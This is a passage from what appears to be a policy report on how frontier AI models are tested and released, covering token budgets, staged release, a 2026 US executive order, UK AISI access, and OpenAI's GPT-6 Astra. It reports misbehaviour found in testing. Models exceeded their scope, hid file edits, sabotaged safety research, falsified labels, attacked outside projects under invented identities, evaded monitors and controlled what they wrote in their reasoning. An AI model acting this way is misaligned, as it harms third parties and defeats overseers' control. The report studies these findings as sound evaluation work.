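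A finding can become outdated like this because the developer keeps changing the model under the same product name, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. The changes affect behaviour as well as ability, sometimes for the better. In one outside test, the model had to continue work in which it appeared to have already begun undermining AI safety research. The earlier of two Mythos checkpoints continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. A tester who saw only the earlier checkpoint would have overestimated this problem and underestimated the model's hacking skills.

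Andon Labs ran its vending-machine simulation only on an earlier version of Mythos Preview. In the simulation, the model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off in order to dictate the competitor's prices. Anthropic expected the final model to behave somewhat better but had no result to confirm this, because it never gave Andon access to that model. Anthropic said it regretted not doing so.

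### The effect of the computing budget

Even with the right checkpoint, the result depends on how much work the testers let the model do. They usually set a limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a cyber range, but 2.5 million for each task in the narrower set it uses to track progress.

AISI deliberately chose the low limit to keep results comparable between models, and acknowledges that it understates what they can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. Even with it, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more.

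AISI's July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, showed how much the token limit matters. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported that Mythos Preview could not complete the attack. AISI also estimated the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

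Long tasks need far more tokens than short ones. AISI found that a task a person finishes in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these most closely resemble a real attack. The resulting underestimate of a model's ability also grows over time, because newer models make better use of a large budget. AISI measured progress over the past year as about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

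Extra computing did not help on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an attack to see if it succeeds. This makes hacking one of the subjects where a test with a small computing budget is most misleading. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

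*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a conference paper on this kind of testing, describes a full evaluation of five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. That makes 535 runs and up to about 27 billion tokens, twenty times the maximum at AISI's low limit. Testers with enough money and generous usage limits can carry out many runs at once, but each step in a run depends on the one before, so a long run takes time however many computers they have.

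In another outside test of Mythos Preview, testers asked it to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. It found four, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card attributes the failure to find the fifth partly to the model's shortcomings and partly to a lack of time, since the experiments were slow and the testers could run only a limited number.

Small runs are still useful. The paper found that 20 runs of up to 1 million tokens each were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but it was hard to predict which tasks only the new model could solve. A quick test can therefore show that a model is better than the last one without revealing its new abilities, which are what someone deciding whether to release it most needs to know about.

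AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Below that budget, a test score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so April's result of 3 in 10 probably understated the ability of even the early checkpoint. The AI researcher Noam Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that testers should publish a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score, and that companies' safety frameworks should account for realistic high-budget use.

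### Staged release as a remedy

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview is a good argument for releasing a powerful model in stages. Anthropic kept an early version from most of its staff for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. The team found no sign of dangerous goals, and Anthropic gave staff wider access. The worst behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company. When a researcher asked the model to stop one test running on a server, it shut down everyone else's similar tests, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it got round a restriction on editing files and kept its changes out of the record.

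Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of this kind, nearly all with early versions, and adjusted the model's training in response. It said the 24-hour check had missed the problem because the behaviour was rare and tended to occur in long working sessions, which automated tests imitate badly. The small group with access had also tried too narrow a range of work. Real use by more people solved both problems. A restricted release can extend that use beyond the company while the developer can still change or withdraw the model.

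The extra weeks also let AISI correct its estimate before the public got a model of this class. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Part of the increase may reflect the money spent on the search, as Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits. But attackers can't exploit a flaw after the general release if it was repaired during the restricted one.

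A restricted release exposes its first users, and anyone whose systems the model can reach from theirs, to risks that nobody has finished measuring. Some outside pilot users had received the early versions that misbehaved most, although none reported a serious incident. Anthropic urged its partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do lasting harm. Testing can also endanger outsiders. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5, a later model in the family, had pursued an unapproved attack.

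A developer also learns less about deliberate misuse than about accidents from a restricted release. Anthropic had vetted its partners, so few were likely to behave like criminals. It also let them use the model in ways it planned to block in a general release. Its automated monitors watched for misuse of the model's hacking skills but did not stop any exchange, because the partners needed those skills for defensive work. Nine weeks of such use could not show how well the filters on a public product would resist an attacker, so red-teamers still had to test that separately.

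A restricted release can also limit who tests the model. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The New York Times. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talks with Anthropic but no direct access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September 2026, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI itself had no access to Mythos 5.1 that September, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that it was testing the newest generation of models a month later.

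One company also cannot keep an ability out of circulation for long. Within about a month of the Mythos announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 could also complete one of its ranges, The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 in 10 attempts, the same rate as the early Mythos checkpoint. Connor Attridge, a visiting researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told PoliticsHome that competitive pressure might keep other developers from taking as much care as Anthropic had.

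Models with published weights also limit how much time a restricted release can gain. In July 2026, AISI found that the best of them matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, anyone will be able to download a comparable model within months of a restricted release. Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, so matching it may take longer.

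Staged release is still a good way to lengthen testing when the developer runs the model on its own computers, provided that outside testers get the same checkpoint as the first users and keep their access as the model changes. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through an API and test it then. After publishing the weights, the developer can no longer limit who uses the model, add a filter that users can't remove, or replace copies that people have already downloaded.

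## The US order of June 2026: up to 30 days of government access

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can give federal agencies access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other organisations get it. Participation is voluntary, and the order covers only models with advanced hacking skills. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, attributes the order to concern about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced eight weeks before the signing.

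### How a model comes under the order

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the leading role to security agencies. Three bodies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult others, including NIST, the parent of the testing centre CAISI. The order does not name CAISI or specify which agency tests a model during the 30 days. It refers only to access for "the Federal Government".

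A developer first asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". Agencies measure the model's hacking skills with a classified benchmark and compare the result with a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides whether the model is covered, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's secrets. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

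The 30 days come before the release to these partners, not the public release, which can make a large difference. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use nine weeks after the restricted release of Mythos Preview. If agencies had received Mythos Preview 30 days before the restricted release and kept their access, they would have had 93 days before the public got a model of that class. A developer that skips the partner stage would presumably offer 30 days at most. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that gave agencies the model for three days would still be within the order.

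The benchmark is classified, so developers can't check for themselves whether a model is covered. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins wrote in *President Trump signs executive order establishing AI cybersecurity and frontier model framework* that developers of models with significant cyber capabilities should expect to have to ask the government. The order does not define "trusted partners."

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing partners. The paper acknowledges that adding an assessor would take time. Unless the agencies started earlier, that time would come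 out of the same 30 days.

The order is also narrow, because its threshold measures only hacking ability. A model could give expert help with a pathogen or deceive its users and still fall below it. The order therefore includes no counterpart to AISI's work on biological safeguards or Apollo's on alignment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety to security.

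Section 3 ends with an assurance to the industry that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. The assurance limits only how officials may read that section, so the government keeps any powers it has under other laws, such as export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue merely because the government had ignored the assurance.

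### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, that draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release and formal authority for the government to evaluate frontier models. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), drawing on Politico, says instead that the draft "called on" developers to make covered models available, so it is uncertain how binding the 90 days would have been.

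Trump cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Several technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, was among those who called Trump. Twelve days later Trump signed the version with a voluntary access period of up to 30 days.

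Supporters of a strong review cited national security. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration, in which one side worried that advanced models could dramatically speed up cyberattacks. The testing of GPT-4 offers some support for a review as long as 90 days, since testers reportedly found dangerous capabilities only after two months.

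Trump objected that the draft "could dull America's edge on AI technology". People who share this view think every day of review helps foreign competitors, above all China. Their argument has some force because new models come out so quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by only ten weeks, so a 90-day review of Opus 4.5 would still have been running when Opus 4.6 was ready.

Parts of the industry liked the 30-day version. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, welcomed a "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. She expected it to prioritize strengthening critical infrastructure and repairing vulnerabilities. By this reasoning, the month is useful even if testing takes less time, because defenders can start fixing the vulnerabilities the model finds.

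These arguments concern competition, authority and time for defenders, and they do not explain why the tests would take 30 days. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the review might be too short to identify the risks, the criteria might cover too few models, and major developers might not take part. Still, 30 days would clearly improve on recent practice. CAISI had one week for its cyber tests of Opus 4.6, and a month would allow several rounds of the long, expensive hacking runs that AISI found most informative.

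### Export controls and a staggered launch

The government intervened in two releases before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. The Center for American Progress writes that the controls forced both models out of public access. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the controls lasted until 30 June. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the administration, which in February had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

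OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it then limited the launch to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" because he had planned an open launch. He said the company was working with the government to reach general availability "as fast as we can". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

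The public therefore waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended. It is unclear how much testing the government did in that time. The order's 30 days come before the partners get a model, but this delay came when the partners already had GPT-5.6.

### The unpublished framework

At the end of July, companies still did not know what the review would involve. Open questions included the exact process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework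 or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Everything publicly known about the order's contents comes from three people connected to it, who leaked them to Axios. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinionated retelling, reports that the framework covers only closed models, not open ones, whose weights anyone can download. It says that agencies review the models in secure environments and that company employees face limits on using a new model during the 30-day review.

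If the last point is right, the review could weaken the developer's own testing. Anthropic discovered the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview only when its staff used the model for ordinary work. A developer whose staff can hardly use a model for a month would find fewer such problems. However, the account is second-hand, and the limits may allow exceptions for safety work.

The exemption for open models is hard to defend on security grounds alone, because a developer can't recall a released open model if someone later finds a problem. The arguments for it are that review would burden smaller developers and researchers, and that the best open models have lagged several months behind closed ones in hacking ability.

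By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Stan complained that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. A start-up planning a powerful model can't budget for a review whose terms it has never seen. On 10 September, CBS News confirmed in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had still not released the framework.

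The order was still secret a month later. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who could read it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain had already run into problems with such sharing.

### Is it a secret licence?

In his analysis for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only" and works like a licensing system. The government decides in private which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The export controls on Anthropic showed other companies what could happen to them, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit its launch. Conner says that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do, and that experts across the political spectrum share this view.

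Conner is most worried about favouritism. He suggests that, without published criteria, an administration could call the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee the same status. It could also hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant that power openly, for limited periods, with disclosure and court review.

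The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary, and the order's assurance against licensing supports this legally. A senior official later defended government review as standard policy for American companies' new models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of Trump's task force on AI, made a more political case on 4 November, saying the aim was to give Americans confidence in the companies (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Otherwise, he warned, 535 legislators might write a law that "could kill the industry".

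Conner is right that a request carries more weight when the government has just forced a competitor's model off the market. But he infers OpenAI's motive from the timing, and the company may have had other reasons to cooperate. The order also doesn't apply to every developer or set a penalty for releasing a model without permission, as a licensing law would. "Informal approval" describes the known facts better than "licensing". Informal approval may be worse for companies, though, because a licence comes with written rules and a way to appeal.

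### Use of the 30 days since August

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a model spending a full 30 days in government review. The GPT-5.6 case came before the framework was ready. The senior official's remark suggests that reviews of other models took place, but he gave no dates or lengths. Because the agencies keep the process and results secret, they could have used the full 30 days several times without outsiders knowing.

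Later announcements dealt with matters other than the access period. Michael promised in early November that the task force would set out the laws and regulations for AI developers within a week or two. On 3 December officials met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. It mentions no change to the 30-day limit. An auditor hired by the company might see more of a model's development than an agency does in a month, but it would answer to the company.

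The 30-day limit also depends on an executive order, which a president can revoke at any time, as Trump did with President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) points out.

### Britain's place in the queue

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI, the British institute, was one of only a handful of organisations to get both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). But when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, AISI had not tested it. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

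On 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting. In a letter to the committee's chair that month, de Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. He wrote that AISI was in daily contact with companies including Anthropic and still got some of the world's most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He said AISI could test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps".

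His reply makes the loss look limited, since AISI could still follow the general advance in capabilities through other companies' models. But AISI could not tell the British government what Mythos 5.1 itself could do, and one company's model may improve because of changes that its rivals' models lack.

Later in September, Politico reported a likely explanation. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior US official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before allies got them. He explained that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed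 the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

This request probably kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek retelling of the Politico story, quotes Anthropic's announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. This suggests the government had a say in who got the model. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra fits less well with the official's claim of a consistent policy. Perhaps US agencies had finished with that model first, or the administration applied the policy less strictly than he implied.

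The American argument has some merit, because every additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal a model, and an early copy of a strong hacking model would be valuable to an attacker. But AISI had handled such models for years, and an ally's testers can find flaws that American testers miss. For example, AISI and CAISI found entirely different flaws in ChatGPT agent.

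On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, describes this as a reversal of the American policy. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan did not say whether AISI could now start testing at the same time as US agencies or still had to wait for them. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

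### What it costs to test second

A tester who has to wait for another loses more than its place in the queue. If the developer keeps its launch date, every day of the first review comes out of the second tester's window. Suppose that a developer has a model ready for testing 42 days before its planned launch, and that each agency keeps its access until then:

| Order of testing | First agency's window | Second agency's window |
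|---|---|---|
| Both agencies start at once | 42 days | 42 days |
| The second starts after a 12-day review | 42 days | 30 days |
| The second starts after a 30-day review | 42 days | 12 days |
| The same 30-day review, but the model is a week late | 35 days | 5 days |

The last row shows how easily the second agency can lose testing time. The first agency still gets its full 30 days, so the one-week delay cuts the second agency's time from 12 days to five. In 12 days, AISI could finish the standard tier of tests in its pilot scheme, which takes one to two weeks. In five days, it could run only its quick automated tests, with little time to check the results.

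The second agency's findings also reach the developer last, when there is least time to act on them. If the first agency's results are classified, the second has to repeat some of the first agency's work. The order allows American agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention foreign governments.

The advantage of testing second is that the agency can check any repairs made after the first review, on a version closer to the final one. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent before AISI could check the last round of fixes. But the developer has to reserve enough time before launch for both reviews. If the Americans take 30 days and the British two weeks, the developer has to hand over the model more than six weeks before launch, not counting time for repairs.

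A staged release could make up for the lost time if the second agency were among the trusted partners, because it could then test during the restricted phase. But the US government helps choose those partners, and for Mythos 5.1 all of them were American.

### The British debate on a legal duty

AISI can't insist on a turn to test a model because its access depends on voluntary agreements. In July 2025, well before AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1, a Member of Parliament asked whether the government would give it statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by the regulators who know each field, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Parallel Parliament also records a similar question in the House of Lords that October, about binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the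 government and emphasised AISI's scientific research.

Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a tool that reads X-rays or screens job applicants, because the danger depends on what people do with it. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because no single regulator is responsible for a model that can help with hacking, biology and fraud, and once people are using the model, it is too late to test it before release.

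Pressure for legislation grew in 2026. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker called for principles such as transparency and accountability to be written into law, and for businesses to appoint officers responsible for AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That proposal was broader than a duty to submit models for testing. In September, after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, a Commons committee asked Narayan for an update on AI safety (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Bloomberg reported in October that some politicians were urging the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to regulate American developers more strictly.

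A legal duty could fix a minimum testing period and the kind of access AISI must get, and a company could not then reduce either to meet a launch date. It would be hard to enforce against companies based abroad. Britain could bar a developer from selling an untested model to British customers, but a developer under pressure from the White House might release the model elsewhere. British companies would lose a useful product, and AISI would still not have the model. A duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not offered it to anyone there.

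## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: releases held back, and assessors inside the company

In 2026, test results changed OpenAI's release plans twice. In August the company found that GPT-6 Astra might be capable of serious cyberattacks without human help, so it paused part of the work on the model and delayed its release. In September it dropped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In 2025, by contrast, the press had reported that launch dates determined how long OpenAI tested. But outside testers seem to have gained little from the delay of GPT-6 Astra, since Apollo Research had only three days to test it.

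### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of concern for hacking ability, "High" and "Critical". GPT-5.6 Sol was at "High". A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

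After a few days of tests in early August, OpenAI concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A few days were enough because OpenAI acted as soon as its tests failed to show that the model was below that level, without waiting for proof that the model had reached it.

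OpenAI then paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had no part in the attack. It held back some larger runs for longer, but those were for future versions of the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that some of Astra's training and tests already met the new standards, while many other jobs had to wait for OpenAI to upgrade their environments. OpenAI restarted its large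 training run on 28 August.

OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). The main evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a web browser and an operating system, supervising it but giving it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It took up to 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system.

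Irregular, an outside cybersecurity firm, got a less alarming result than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two teams may have chosen different targets, and OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents. Someone with only Irregular's result might have rated Astra below Critical.

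Astra's release began on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. According to The Next Web (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. This first stage was much shorter than the nine weeks between the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI's original launch date is unclear, so the length of the delay is too.

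### Apollo's three days

OpenAI said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra. If the testers started only then, they had at most 27 days before the release. The firmest figure is for Apollo. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo tested Astra for three days and had fast access to a nearly final checkpoint and its reasoning traces for two of them.

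Apollo tested whether Astra would deceive people or sabotage their work. In one scenario, the model had to label data for research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, Astra's true rate in this scenario was probably between 0.10% and 0.27%. In some follow-up conversations, it repeated its false claims to a person or didn't disclose what it had done. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data could cause harm, Astra gave no false labels in 20,000 runs.

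Apollo still did not conclude that Astra was well aligned. The model's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given so much evaluation awareness and so little time, Apollo believed the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. It had reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 seven months earlier. Apollo had enough test runs, including 30,000 of one scenario, but it lacked scenarios that the model would mistake for real use.

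Reading the model's reasoning may also become less useful. METR had relied on reasoning traces to judge whether GPT-5 was hiding its abilities, but OpenAI found that Astra had far more control than Sol over what it wrote in them. In traces of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, and Sol 16.1%. Testers once asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide the longer reasoning that hard problems require, so testers should still be able to spot complicated schemes in the traces.

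### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI built a new test for Astra around supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. Models had recently attempted such attacks on real open-source projects. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Other AI models simulated all the websites, tools and people in the test.

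Astra sometimes left its assigned target and attacked outside projects. It made useful contributions to win the developers' trust, invented identities to deceive them and wrote malicious code. According to the system card, it did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

AISI published its findings on 28 September. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. The system card gives a lower rate for Astra, 12%. The reason for the difference is unclear, but AISI may have used different runs or counted differently.

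OpenAI knew about the behaviour before the release. It described AISI's findings in the system card it published on release day, and the card's list of later changes includes none to that part. It is less certain whether OpenAI also knew the 29.2% figure. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, which presented Astra as much better behaved than Sol.

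OpenAI had evidence for that claim, including a simulation of how Astra would behave in ordinary work. The company took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use of AI and had each model continue the conversation. Another model, asked to pick the original continuation from a pair, chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. With a perfect simulation, the figure would have been 50%. OpenAI also tested both models with a "honeypot", a vulnerable computer that they had no permission to attack, as in the Hugging Face incident.

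| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tried to attack the honeypot | 56% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Apollo: falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI: completed an attack on outside targets | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better than Sol in three of these tests and much worse in AISI's. One possible explanation is that Sol attempted supply-chain attacks as often as Astra but lacked the skill to complete their many steps. Another is that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce the kind of misbehaviour it tested for. Six days after the release, OpenAI added an explanation of how the honeypot test related to Astra's training, and warned that a model without failures in these tests might still misbehave elsewhere. AISI had based its test on a different kind of incident, so it was a better check of whether Astra's improvement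 extended beyond the situations OpenAI had in mind.

OpenAI could defend the release by pointing out that the public version had its filters switched on and that clear instructions almost eliminated the attacks, though users don't always state what is off limits. A monitor could also pause the model if it seemed to be exceeding its instructions, but OpenAI admitted that a harmful action could happen before the monitor intervened. OpenAI could also argue that Astra might have behaved better in a real environment, since it had often considered that AISI's might be simulated. In earlier incidents, however, other companies' models had wrongly called real systems simulated and then attacked them. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model.

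### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. The agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to a summary of the decision in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. AISI had found the same general fault in the previous version, though OpenAI's tests may have involved quite different situations.

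The two decisions suggest that OpenAI gave its own test results more weight than AISI's. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had respected the limits of its task in the honeypot test, despite AISI's finding. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed OpenAI's own tests. The decisions may also have differed because the July attack had brought OpenAI under heavy scrutiny, or because the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra seemed sufficient. Either way, outsiders had to trust OpenAI's account of tests that it had designed, run and judged itself.

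On 30 November, Grande (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had cited their recent pauses in testing and releasing models when they called for tighter guardrails on advanced AI. The pauses show that a developer can give up a launch date when its tests go badly. But they were voluntary, so a company under more commercial pressure could decide not to pause.

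### Checks before and after the release

Pre-release tests come too late for dangers like the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its safeguards "across all stages of the training process". It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

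For Astra, the new checks start during training. The computer environment has to meet the security requirements before a job can run. Automated monitors then check the model's reasoning and actions, and if they detect something dangerous, they alert staff who can stop the job. Before employees can use a new Astra model as a coding agent, it has to pass a set of alignment tests, which OpenAI calls "blocking". A model that passes goes first to a restricted group, then to more of the staff. After release, OpenAI uses a similar monitor on customers' work, though it doesn't cover every way of connecting to the model.

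Checking a model this early lets engineers change the training if they find a fault, before the company has announced a launch. It also limits the harm the model can do inside the company. But Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed the model's worst behaviour, which is a reason to continue monitoring after a model passes.

The monitors have weaknesses too. OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in a copy of the company's internal systems without getting caught. A monitor designed for this test, with access to everything the model wrote and did, caught almost all the sabotage. The monitoring system OpenAI used in practice was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-level alert, which calls in the security team. An outside tester with only a copy of the model could not have found these weaknesses, because they depend on how OpenAI's monitors and staff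 work.

### The case for working inside the company

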